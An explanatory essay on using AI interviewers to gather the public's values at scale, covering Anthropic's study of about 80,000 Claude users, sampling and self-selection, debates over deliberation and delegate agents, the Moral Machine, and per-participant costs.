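# Asking Millions of People What They Value Through AI: Cost, Representativeness and Depth

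## How an AI-run consultation works, from invitation to summary

Value elicitation means asking people what they care about, or how something should behave, to guide a decision. Opinion polls, public hearings and customer interviews are examples. A newer method uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as an AI interviewer that asks set questions and writes follow-up questions based on each person's answers. Because one model can hold a great many conversations at once, in dozens of languages, some AI developers and civic groups conclude that they could gather the values of very large populations, perhaps billions of people, at little cost. They would then use the answers to shape AI systems and the policies that govern them.

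Interest in the public's values arises because someone has to decide when a chatbot should refuse a request and how firmly it should push back against a user who is wrong. Technical skill does not settle these questions, because users want opposite things. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude users about their worries. Its report *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) found that 12% thought AI was too restricted and 11% thought it too permissive or agreeable. AI companies make these choices for now, but in a separate Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

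The company also had a more practical reason for asking. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's existing tools could analyse what happened inside conversations with Claude, but not what people did with the output afterwards or how they felt about it. Anthropic first tried its interviewer on 1,250 professionals from crowdworker platforms (1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs). Of these participants, 65% said AI's main role in their work was to help with a task rather than do it for them, but only 47% of tasks in the company's records of actual Claude use looked like that. The two groups may have differed, people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, or they may see themselves as more involved than they are. Anthropic lists these explanations without choosing among them.

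### Many people or long answers

Researchers who want to know what people think have usually had to choose between surveys and interviews. A survey puts the same questions, mostly with fixed answers, to thousands of people. The results are easy to count and compare, but respondents can choose only among answers the researcher thought of. In an interview, people can answer in their own words, and the interviewer can ask what they meant. But each conversation takes a trained person's time, and the transcripts take more time to read, so interview studies tend to be small. *Can AI interview?* (2026) traces this problem back to 1944, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld saw reconciling scale with depth as a fundamental challenge for social research.

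AI interviewers appeal to researchers because they seem to remove the choice between interviewing people in depth and interviewing many of them, if the interviews are good enough to be worth having. Anthropic told participants in its December study to expect a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. At that length, the 80,508 interviews in the results, which were held in 70 languages, would total about 13,000 to 20,000 hours. One human interviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need seven to ten years to do them.

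### The invitation

Before anyone is invited, according to Anthropic's description of the tool, researchers define the study's questions and goals. Claude then drafts an interview guide, which the researchers edit and finalise. In the trial with professionals, the system prompt (standing directions that the model follows throughout a conversation) included instructions on good interviewing practice.

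For one week in December 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up window to invite everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part. The blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* describes the invitation appearing in the Claude desktop app on 9 December, under a heading about "Your vision for the future of AI". Sources differ slightly on who else saw it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Debuts Interviewer Tool to Understand How People Really Use AI* refers to "select users" from 4 December, whereas Anthropic later said it had invited every account holder. Anthropic's published terms for the December sessions cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but exclude its commercial products, so people who used Claude only through an employer's account could not take part.

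The 80,508 participants lived in 159 countries. About 23,000 were in North America, 15,000 in Western Europe, 5,000 in South Asia and 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic's main report doesn't state how many people received the invitation or what share of them accepted (the response rate).

Most disputes about large consultations involve three terms that survey researchers use for this step. The *target population* is the people whose views a study aims to describe. For the same 80,508 interviews, it could be Claude users, users of any AI, or all of humanity. *Coverage error* arises when some of the target population could never have received an invitation. A pop-up in the app covers nearly all people with personal Claude accounts, but if the target is humanity, it misses everyone without an account. *Self-selection* can occur even when the invitation reaches everybody, because people choose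 whether to take part, and those who do may differ from those who decline. The blogger accepted out of curiosity, as "someone who builds technology", and a person bored by AI would have had less reason to accept.

The classic remedy for self-selection is a *probability sample*, in which every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its survey panel this way. It draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, writes to them with a small payment enclosed, and uses birthdays to pick one adult in each household. The list covers only an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. People who are chosen can also decline to reply, so some self-selection remains.

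A *quota sample* is cheaper. The researcher accepts volunteers until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If half of adults are women, for example, the researcher stops recruiting women once they fill half the places. But people who volunteer may be unusual in ways the quotas don't control.

*Weighting* means counting some answers more than others, after they are collected, so that the sample matches the population on measured traits. Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of a country but only 10% of a sample, and 60% of older people favour a rule, compared with 30% of younger people. The raw result is 33% in favour (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30). If each older person counts three times and each younger person about 0.78 times, both groups match their shares of the population and the result becomes 39% (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30). The correction works as long as the older people in the sample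 think like the older people outside it.

Anthropic invited all its personal users to take part in its study and interviewed everyone who agreed, without using random selection or quotas. It originally wrote that 67% of people globally "view AI positively". A day after publication, it changed the sentence to say that 67% of *interviewees* expressed net positive sentiment. The first version treated the world as the target population. How well a self-selected group of Claude users represents anyone else is a separate question.

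### The conversation

Anthropic's main report quotes three of the interview questions. The rest of the script is visible because some participants posted their transcripts online. The visual-effects artist behind *Interview with Claude* (2025) and a programmer who makes games, in *what the ai*, heard the same fixed wording as the blogger, in the same order. In each case the interviewer introduced itself as an AI from Anthropic, suggested voice dictation for anyone who preferred not to type, and asked participants to leave out private matters such as health details. (All three brought up ADHD or a spell of poor mental health anyway.) The conversation then ran roughly as follows:

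1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you had a magic wand, what would you have AI help you with?
3. What would that make possible, or what is the larger hope behind it?
4. When has AI already taken a step toward that vision?
5. How might AI develop in ways that go against the vision, or against what you value?
6. Why would that be contrary to what you want?
7. A return to some earlier remark, with an offer to stop there instead.
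8. Is there anything else that the company should understand?

The first, second, fourth, fifth and eighth questions barely changed across transcripts. The interviewer based the others on what the person had just said. Before nearly every question, it also paraphrased the last answer and sometimes asked whether it had understood correctly.

A follow-up question can bring out details that a written questionnaire would miss. Asked about a time when AI had helped, the visual-effects artist described boarding a flight, remembering an unstarted rendering job (the slow process that turns a project file into finished images) and starting it remotely by phone, but didn't mention AI. When the interviewer asked what part AI had played, the artist realised that the story had left out the main point, which was that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found the right file and launched the job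 from a half-remembered description.

Participants used the open question at the end to raise subjects the script did not cover. The blogger described a period of stress in which a chatbot had encouraged a spiral of dark thoughts, and the interviewer then asked how designers could prevent that kind of harm. The artist asked Anthropic's staff whether they considered a single mother doing data entry "redundant".

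Under Anthropic's terms, Claude could draw on a user's earlier conversations during the interview if the user had switched on Memory, a feature that carries information from one chat to the next. At one point Claude mentioned the artist's work with n8n, an automation tool that appears nowhere else in the posted transcript. That detail may have come from Memory, or the model may have invented it. Interview answers did not enter Memory. Anthropic could keep them for up to five years, use them for research and to improve its models, and publish them without identifying details. The blogger found that the conversation did not stay in the ordinary chat history and was glad to have saved a copy.

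### From transcripts to percentages

Anthropic seems to have excluded some responses before its analysis. Particle.news' *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, a short news summary, puts the starting number at 112,846, which would mean that about 29% were excluded. The company's main report does not give that figure or a full set of exclusion rules. It does mention filtering out people who did not answer the question about concerns. That filter apparently applied to only part of the analysis, because *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, gives the share of substantive answers as 97.6% on the magic-wand question and 88.1% on concerns.

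Anthropic had Claude sort the 80,508 interviews because there were too many for a small team to read. Its researchers built classifiers by instructing Claude to read each conversation and assign it to categories. The classifier had to pick one main category for each person's wishes, but it could apply as many labels as fitted to their concerns. Someone who wanted both more free time and a cure for a disease is therefore counted only once, and the wish percentages add up to 100%, including the 1% of people who expressed no wish. The concern percentages add up to far more than 100% because one person can be counted under several concerns.

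Other classifiers scored the transcripts. One rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and the figure of 67% is the share of people who scored 5 or above. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second report on the same interviews, gives examples from a similar scale for productivity. A participant who said a website now took four or five days instead of months scored 7, one who did a four-hour job in half the time scored 5, and one who needed several attempts to get a usable fix scored 2, meaning no change. For 42% of people there was no clear indication either way. The interviewer had not asked directly about many of the traits in that report, including occupation and career stage, so the classifiers inferred them from passing remarks. They could infer career stage in only about half the interviews, and Anthropic warns that some of the inferences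 could be wrong.

Claude also pulled out representative quotes. A small team of researchers worked with the transcripts after identifying details were removed. Before publishing a quote, staff checked it by hand for anything that might still identify the speaker.

### What the participants wanted and feared

The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work. Personal growth and wellbeing came next at 14%, then help with organising daily life (also 14%), free time (11%) and financial independence (10%). But when the interviewer asked what the extra efficiency would give them, many people who had begun with productivity talked about life outside work, and a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being faster at work had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday. The follow-up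 question therefore helped to determine which category a person was placed in, though Anthropic does not count how many answers changed in this way.

When asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward their vision, 81% said yes. Respondents' worries were more varied, averaging 2.3 per person. The most common was unreliable output (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Only 7% raised the possibility of AI escaping control or threatening human survival, and 11% had no concerns. The same person often had both hopes and fears. Those who valued AI for emotional support, for example, were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Answers also varied by region, with the wish to start a business with AI's help most prominent in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, while people in North America and Oceania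 were more interested in help managing a busy life.

Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study (one based on open answers rather than fixed choices) ever conducted. It names the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" as the nearest precedents, each with around 60,000 participants. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the first as between 52,000 and 59,000 testimonies about genocide, in 40 languages, and the second as a synthesis of the experiences of people in 60 countries. The article advises care with the comparison because the depth and stakes of those projects "were of a different order". Participant counts don't reflect the difference between a testimony about genocide and a 15-minute conversation about the uses of a chatbot.

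At the end of each posted interview, the AI interviewer told the participant that Anthropic would publish its findings and build Claude to reflect them. In its March report, Anthropic also promised another round of interviews, with a small subset of users, about whether Claude was making their lives better over time. In December 2026, it published *Wellbeing and AI use*, a study of about 2,000 Claude users. Their wellbeing tended to be more closely associated with how they approached AI than with how much they used Claude.

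## Four views on asking millions of people what they value

Anthropic could hold more than 80,000 interviews in a week because it needed no human interviewers. People who run consultations, surveys and citizens' assemblies disagree about how valuable this is. Some think the shortage of interviewers was the main obstacle to hearing the public, and that AI has removed it. Survey statisticians care more about who answers than about how many do. Democratic theorists point out that people work out what they value by learning and arguing, and that answering a company's questions gives nobody power over the company. Others doubt that most people will ever have time to take part in all the decisions that affect them, and want AI agents to speak on people's behalf.

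Many people hold more than one of these views. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, campaigns for citizens' assemblies and is also a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs large online consultations about AI.

### Hearing more people in their own words

The case for breadth begins with how few people influence AI now. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a call for partners in a series of worldwide consultations, says that by default a small percentage of people make choices that affect everyone, such as when to release a model, which principles should guide its behaviour, and how well it should serve different languages and cultures. The organisation calls this "a recipe for blind spots, overlooked points of failure, and monoculture". Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, warns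 that "private defaults become global rules".

On this reasoning, a mass consultation should be compared with the present arrangement, in which a few employees guess what the public wants. A consultation can have serious faults and still improve on that. In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project expected its first pilots to be "imperfect and flawed" but wanted to go ahead within months anyway, so that the public could help determine what "the good" should look like.

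Existing methods give most people few ways to take part. Jigsaw, a Google unit, observes in *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* that Americans who are eager to share their views can answer a poll, join a focus group or vote every couple of years, and that generalising from polls and focus groups loses nuance. Putting more people in a room doesn't help either, because a thousand people at a town hall who all try to talk and listen at once produce noise, according to *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023).

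AI offers two ways around this. Anthropic gives each person a private conversation. Jigsaw lets people write in their own words, respond to what others have written, and vote on propositions that AI has drawn from everyone's contributions. We the People, Jigsaw's project with the Napolitan Institute, does this with just over 2,500 Americans, so the "size of the nation" in the title describes a goal rather than the project's current scale.

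The idea of using AI to ask millions of people what they value is older than the tools for doing it. In 2023, OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* described the trade-off between nuance and scale as a classic problem that AI might ease. It quoted Saffron Huang, then at the Collective Intelligence Project, who hoped to "directly feed people's values into the technology and iterate on that". Huang later led Anthropic's interviews with Claude users. Anthropic's report on them argues that public debate lacks a picture of AI "going well" based on the aspirations of people who already use it. A questionnaire with fixed answers would be a poor way to find that picture.

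The people who make this case are fairly careful about its limits. Anthropic notes that its interviewees were active users who had already found AI worth using, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears. The Collective Intelligence Project uses stratified sampling, dividing a population into groups and recruiting from each. None of the three organisations claims it can interview billions of people.

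### Where the "billions" come from

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the best-known statements about consulting all of humanity. His idea of what people would do in such a consultation changed between 2023 and 2025.

In March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman what an AI should do when people disagree about harmful speech. Altman's answer appears in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. In his "dream scenario", every person on earth would have a thoughtful conversation about the limits on AI, modeled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution. They would debate and agree on overall rules, within which each country, and then each user, could make narrower choices. Altman called this "impractical as stated" and asked how close anyone could get to it. People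 would persuade one another without an AI interviewer, and developers would then build the agreed rules into their systems. OpenAI would stay heavily involved because it was accountable for its products and knew more about what was coming.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the question with Tang. According to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told him that Altman's global deliberation would need "multiple zooming levels" and several methods running at once, including assemblies of randomly selected people.

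By November 2024, Altman had moved from the idea of a worldwide debate to one of private conversations with people around the world. Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*, reports an interview at Harvard Business School in which Altman described a "thought experiment". An AI would talk with each person for a couple of hours about their value system, and would then have to accept that it couldn't make everybody happy all the time. Confino uses the word "billions", which does not appear in the quotations from Altman. The proposal assumed that developers had become surprisingly good at making a model behave in a chosen way, and that they still lacked a statement of what people wanted in many different cases. It also needed AI to conduct the interviews, because two hours with each of 8 billion people would take 16 billion hours, a year's work for eight million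 human interviewers.

Altman was more definite at the TED conference in April 2025. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked whether he would attend a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*, Altman was much more interested in what OpenAI's "hundreds of millions of users want as a whole". He soon widened this from OpenAI's users to all people, saying that "our AI can talk to everybody on earth" and learn their collective preference. The last public figure he could recall for ChatGPT was 500 million weekly users.

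Anderson objected that hundreds of millions of people may want something without foreseeing its consequences. Altman replied that the AI could ask whether a user had considered the matter from someone else's point of view, and then leave the choice to the user. This would restore a little of the debate Altman had imagined in 2023, although a company's product would be presenting the other side of the argument.

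The most detailed recent version comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she writes that the infrastructure to put the same question to "hundreds of millions of people or more" in the same week already exists. She relies on the companies' user counts. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Google's Gemini had more than 900 million, and Meta AI reported a billion.

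Those counts can't simply be added up, because many people use more than one chatbot, and any one service reaches at most roughly an eighth of humanity. They also measure how many people could see an invitation, not how many would accept it. To get billions of participants, rival companies would have to cooperate, most of their users would have to accept, and somebody would have to find another way to reach people who don't use chatbots. Landemore expects input only from a "massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity".

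### Choosing who answers

For a survey statistician, the word "unrepresentative" in that sentence matters more than "massive". A larger sample does not correct self-selection. Suppose half of a population favours some rule for AI, and supporters of the rule are twice as likely as opponents to accept an invitation to discuss it. Two-thirds of the answers will favour the rule. The result is just as wrong with 300 million answers as with 3,000, but the larger study will look far more certain. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, has expressed this argument as a formula.

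A good sample, by contrast, can be small. If everyone in a population has the same chance of selection and everyone selected replies, 1,000 answers will usually put a percentage within about three points of the truth. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 would do for Denmark or for the world. With 80,000 answers, the margin would narrow to about a third of a point, but few decisions about AI could depend on the difference. Someone who holds this view would therefore spend money on reaching a person who ignored the first invitation, even if the same amount could recruit a hundred more volunteers. Pew follows this logic when it draws postal addresses at random and puts money in the envelope.

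Holding a consultation inside an AI product is also arguably unfair to people who don't use it. Someone who loses a job to AI without ever having opened a chatbot has at least as much at stake as an enthusiastic subscriber, but can't use the consultation to object to the product.

Anthropic has acted on this reasoning itself. In the first round of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) questioned 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov, and explained that surveying the general public let it reach people who don't use AI. The fieldwork ran from 1 November to 11 December 2025, overlapping with the invitations to Claude users. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity in each state.

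The sample was large because Anthropic wanted separate results for every state, and aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them. Even so, the margins of error for individual states went as high as 9.1 points, compared with 0.6 for the country. A large sample helps statisticians describe small groups within a population, provided they have recruited each group well.

A strict statistician would still object that the Public Record survey covers only people with internet access, and that YouGov draws on an online panel whose members chose to join. An advocate of AI interviews would object that respondents chose from 17 hopes and rated 20 possible harms, so they could not record a hope that wasn't listed.

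### Time to learn, and power over the result

Open interviews and careful surveys both record what people think when asked. Advocates of deliberation doubt that this is the right thing to collect. Most people have never had a reason to decide, for instance, how an AI system should weigh privacy against safety, and may have no settled view to report. They form one by hearing the facts, meeting people who disagree and having to give reasons. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an introduction to an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) makes the related point that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different regulatory proposals.

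Careful discussion is hard to combine with large numbers of people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes this problem as a "trilemma", following the political scientist James Fishkin. Broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality tend to conflict. A referendum invites everyone and counts each vote equally, but most voters will learn little about the question. A public meeting open to all may produce serious discussion, but mainly among people who are confident and have the evening free. Fishkin prefers a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to learn about a question, discuss it and advise. The lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, and the small size leaves time for discussion, but almost nobody gets to take part.

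Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota wanted to combine the methods. In Fortune (2023), they cited the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe as a precedent. The conference had a multilingual website with 5 million visitors and events with 700,000 participants, alongside four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. They proposed running a global assembly on AI alongside local ones.

Landemore still prefers a worldwide process held in person, but she no longer thinks there is certain to be time for it. Her 2026 plan therefore has three stages:

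1. AI systems consult as many people as they can reach and produce a draft within months. The draft would show where regions disagree instead of averaging their answers.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and replace the parts that do not survive the discussion.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or discard the earlier text.

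She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without declaring the constitutions void. The comparison can also count against her, since women in some of those countries waited more than a century for the vote, and a hurried first draft might be just as hard to change.

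A separate objection concerns power, and better discussion would not answer it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) reserves the term "democratic AI" for cases where democratic systems have substantively influenced or directly controlled an AI system's development, alignment and governance. Companies often use "democratisation" to mean only that many people can use a product. Consultation falls between using a product and controlling it. A company can listen carefully to millions of people and still act only on the findings it likes, with no obligation to explain why it ignored the rest.

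Landemore makes this complaint about Anthropic, which published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a month after the interviews. The constitution sets out how the model should think and behave. A small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and some outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who talk to the model. In her view, Anthropic has shown that mass consultation is feasible and lacks only the will to use it. She wants governments to supply what companies can't: official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results.

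Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that who organises the process matters too. They wrote the essay after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress in AI and promised outside evaluators close access to their systems. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted by a passing hare because the others might leave first. Similarly, an AI company or a government would gain from a shared slowdown only if it could trust its rivals to keep to it. That trust requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. If the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, the evaluators cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly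 that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. By the same reasoning, a consultation that Anthropic ran through Claude could not play this role, however many people took part.

### Agents that speak for absent people

Serving in an assembly takes a lot of time, and even a 15-minute interview becomes a burden if every company and public body wants one. Supporters of delegation start from this shortage of time. In 2019, the researcher César Hidalgo proposed what he called augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a digital "twin" that takes part in politics on their behalf. Each twin would represent only one person, whereas an elected politician has to represent a whole district on every subject.

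Similar proposals go back at least to 2005, but until recently software could not carry on an argument. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. The paper starts from familiar weaknesses of democratic participation: few people vote or take part in other ways, and those who do have little time to research the issues, while legislatures pass thousands of laws. AI makes this harder by adding technical questions faster than the public can study them.

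They see three situations in which an agent could contribute when its owner could not. It could join far more discussions than one person has time for, follow a technical argument that would take its owner months of training to understand, and contribute to decisions that depend on information a company or government can't share widely. Presumably an agent could read a confidential safety test inside a closed discussion, whereas the company would never send that test to thousands of people. Other AI tools for democracy summarise what people have said or help them find common ground, but a human still has to make each contribution at the time.

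In their system, an agent interviews the person it will represent, then joins a written discussion with other people's agents. A separate AI drafts a policy and revises it after each round. Every agent sends one message per round, so none can dominate by talking more often. Agents also use aliases, which hide the social status that gives some human speakers an advantage. A single discussion among millions of agents would take too much computing power, so for larger groups Anthis and colleagues suggest committees of agents whose proposals other committees revise, much as in a legislature.

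Their strongest comparison is with a personal lawyer. People who hire a lawyer still pursue their own interests, but with help from someone who knows the procedure and has a duty to argue for them. This help is especially useful against a large organisation with its own lawyers.

Even so, Anthis and colleagues, who tried the method with 746 people, describe agents as "an amplifier of human input rather than a replacement". A person who isn't in the discussion can't hear a good argument and change their mind. Someone who learns to instruct an agent well may also gain more influence than a neighbour who doesn't. And lawyers have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the person they represent, but software has no settled equivalent. The Collective Intelligence Project wants agents to follow fiduciary rules too. It is also developing tests of whether AI models reproduce, distort or erase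 the views of different social groups. Those tests check how well a model can imitate a group, which is in one respect harder than speaking for someone it has just interviewed, because no member of the group has briefed it.

### What would settle the disagreement

These views are largely compatible. An AI interviewer can question a random sample as easily as a crowd of volunteers, so statisticians would get the selection they want and interviewees could still answer in their own words. A broad consultation can find questions for a mini-public to discuss, and the mini-public can examine the answers. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, designed a process along these lines, in which AI turns points of agreement from large online dialogues into a draft policy, and experts and the public refine it before a final vote. *'Generative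 CI' through Collective Response Systems* likewise presents its methods as a complement to deeper deliberation, and as a fallback where deeper processes are impossible. Delegation also depends on interviews, because an agent has to learn its owner's views.

Some stronger claims do conflict. Altman's suggestion that an AI could learn what "everybody wants" by talking to people assumes that they already know what they want and that those who talk to it are representative of everyone else. If people who volunteer to be interviewed about AI tend to like AI more than others do, adding more volunteers will not bring the result closer to the public's view. The case for breadth is much stronger if willingness to volunteer has little to do with the opinions being measured, or if weighting can correct for the difference. It also depends on the cost of each extra participant staying low after the easy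 volunteers run out, since reaching the remaining people may require payment, translation, or a visit from a human interviewer.

The dispute with the deliberative democrats depends on how much deliberation changes people's answers. If participants would say much the same after a weekend of evidence and argument as they do after 15 minutes with Claude, assemblies are an expensive way to learn what interviews could have revealed. If many would change their minds, the short interview is less useful than it appears. An AI interviewer that offers counterarguments might provide some of the benefit of an assembly, but it could also push people towards the model's opinions.

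Delegation raises a similar problem, because an agent has to represent its owner accurately on questions that never came up in the interview, which are the ones people would most want an agent for. The owner's opinion may also change in ways the agent could not predict. Checking with the owner often would reduce both problems, but it would take up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

One can also check whether the answers change anything by comparing what participants asked for with what a company or government did next, and ask whether it had committed itself in advance. The Collective Intelligence Project asks partners to join its dialogues as a "committed audience", which promises to take the public's views into account in its decisions, a weaker promise than to follow them.

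Evidence cannot settle the whole dispute about power, however. If a system predicted without error what every person on earth would conclude after long reflection, and a company faithfully built its models to match, someone who wants to measure values would have little left to ask for. The arrangement would still fall short of the definition in *Democratic AI is Possible*, because the public could not make the company keep doing this.

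## How many people have been reached and what each one costs

Millions of people answered questions online about machine ethics years before language models could conduct interviews. In June 2016, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. By December 2017, the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million users in 233 countries, dependencies and territories (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). It reached almost 29 times as many people as Anthropic interviewed.

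### One question, 40 million answers

Each screen showed a car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The only question was "What should the self-driving car do?", and users answered by clicking on one of two pictures. A session had 13 dilemmas. The software varied nine factors, including the age, sex, fitness, social status and number of the characters, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. An ordinary survey could not explore nearly that many in one country, let alone in over a hundred, so the huge number of answers was useful in itself.

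The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones.

The team did not pay participants. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* attributes the site's spread mostly to word of mouth, with help from the YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye. Springer Nature Communities' *Inside the Moral Machine*, the team's own account, adds that the site was very popular on Japanese Twitter and on the Russian network VK. At the end of a session, users saw how their choices compared with everyone else's and could share the result with friends, which brought in more users.

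People who arrive this way are an unusual group. Among the roughly half a million who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, men outnumbered women three to one and the most common age was 18. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, while only 130 of the 233 places had at least 100. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population on sex, age, income and education, the order of the preferences stayed the same apart from one weak effect. They still advised policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

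Every dilemma also required the user to sacrifice one group, so people who thought a car should ignore sex or age could not express that view. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of the choices to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Other participants, assigned at random, could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did.

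In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's critique, the Moral Machine team objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, where support for equal treatment fell on several questions but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. The team also had answers from 585,531 users who could express indifference by moving a slider to the midpoint. The preference for saving the young remained strong on the sliders, but the preference for saving people of high social status disappeared.

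Another million users would not have settled this argument, because they would all have seen the same two pictures. An AI interviewer that accepts answers in people's own words might have discovered the missing option within a few dozen conversations. AI therefore mainly adds depth to the Moral Machine, since a website that people enjoyed had already reached many of them.

### The distance to a million interviews

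No AI-led interview study has come close to a million participants. The largest appears to be Anthropic's one-week study of Claude users, with about 80,000. Other projects that use AI to collect or discuss people's views are much smaller. Jigsaw's We the People, for example, has about 2,500 participants.

Anthropic would have needed more than twelve such weeks, each with new participants, to reach a million people. Interviewing everyone on earth would have taken a study about 100,000 times as large.

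### What one participant costs

The cost of a consultation has a part that stays the same however many people take part, and a part that grows with each of them. For n participants:

**total cost = fixed cost + n × (model use + recruitment + payment + translation + human checks + analysis)**

The fixed cost covers designing the questions, building and testing the software, and paying the staff who run the study. The terms in brackets add up to the marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more participant. "Human checks" are checks that the participant is human.

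Model use is the cost that AI has changed most. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. They charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. A language model does not retain a conversation between calls, so the software has to resend the instructions and everything said so far each time it requests a new question.

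Suppose an interview takes 12 calls, the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, and each exchange (a question and its answer) adds 100 tokens. The input is then:

- instructions: 12 × 2,000 = 24,000 tokens
- earlier exchanges: 100 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11) = 6,600 tokens
- total: 30,600 tokens

The output can't exceed 1,200 tokens, even if the model wrote every word of all 12 exchanges. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The interview would cost 6.1 cents for input and 1.2 cents for output, or 7.3 cents in total. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, it would cost less than half a cent, and with Claude Fable 5.2 about 29 cents. These are prices for outside customers, and Anthropic presumably pays less to run its own models.

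Most of the input is the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, sent 12 times. Anthropic charges much less for text that its servers have recently processed and stored (prompt caching). If many interviews ran at once, the instructions would stay stored and the price on Sonnet 5.5 would fall to about 3 cents.

Analysis and translation are also cheap when a model does them. Having Sonnet 5.5 read each transcript ten times, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of output per reading, would cost about 3.7 cents per transcript at the half price Anthropic charges for work that can wait. Translating the transcript for the research team would add 0.7 cents. A careful team would also pay native speakers to check the questions in each language, but that cost depends on the number of languages and is mostly fixed.

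Paying participants costs far more. Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour and sets a minimum of $8, according to its sales page *Get expert human feedback, fast*. It adds a platform fee, usually 42.8% for corporate customers and 33.3% for academic and non-profit ones. At $12 an hour, ten minutes of a participant's time costs $2.00, plus 86 cents in fees for a corporate customer. The table counts the fee as a recruitment cost.

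| Term | One participant | One million participants |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | $0.073 | $73,000 |
| Recruitment | $0.856 | $856,000 |
| Payment | $2.000 | $2,000,000 |
| Translation | $0.007 | $7,000 |
| Human checks | within the fee | within the fee |
| Analysis | $0.037 | $37,000 |
| Total | $2.973 | $2,973,000 |

Payment is two-thirds of the total cost, and payment and the fee together are 96%. The interview itself is about 2.5%. Even this estimate assumes that a panel could supply a million people at its standard price.

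Cheaper models would therefore save very little. Under Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from 31 August, Haiku 4.5 cost ten times as much as Haiku 5.5 does now. On the interview above, that tenfold cut saves about 3 cents, so it takes about seven interviews to save one minute's pay.

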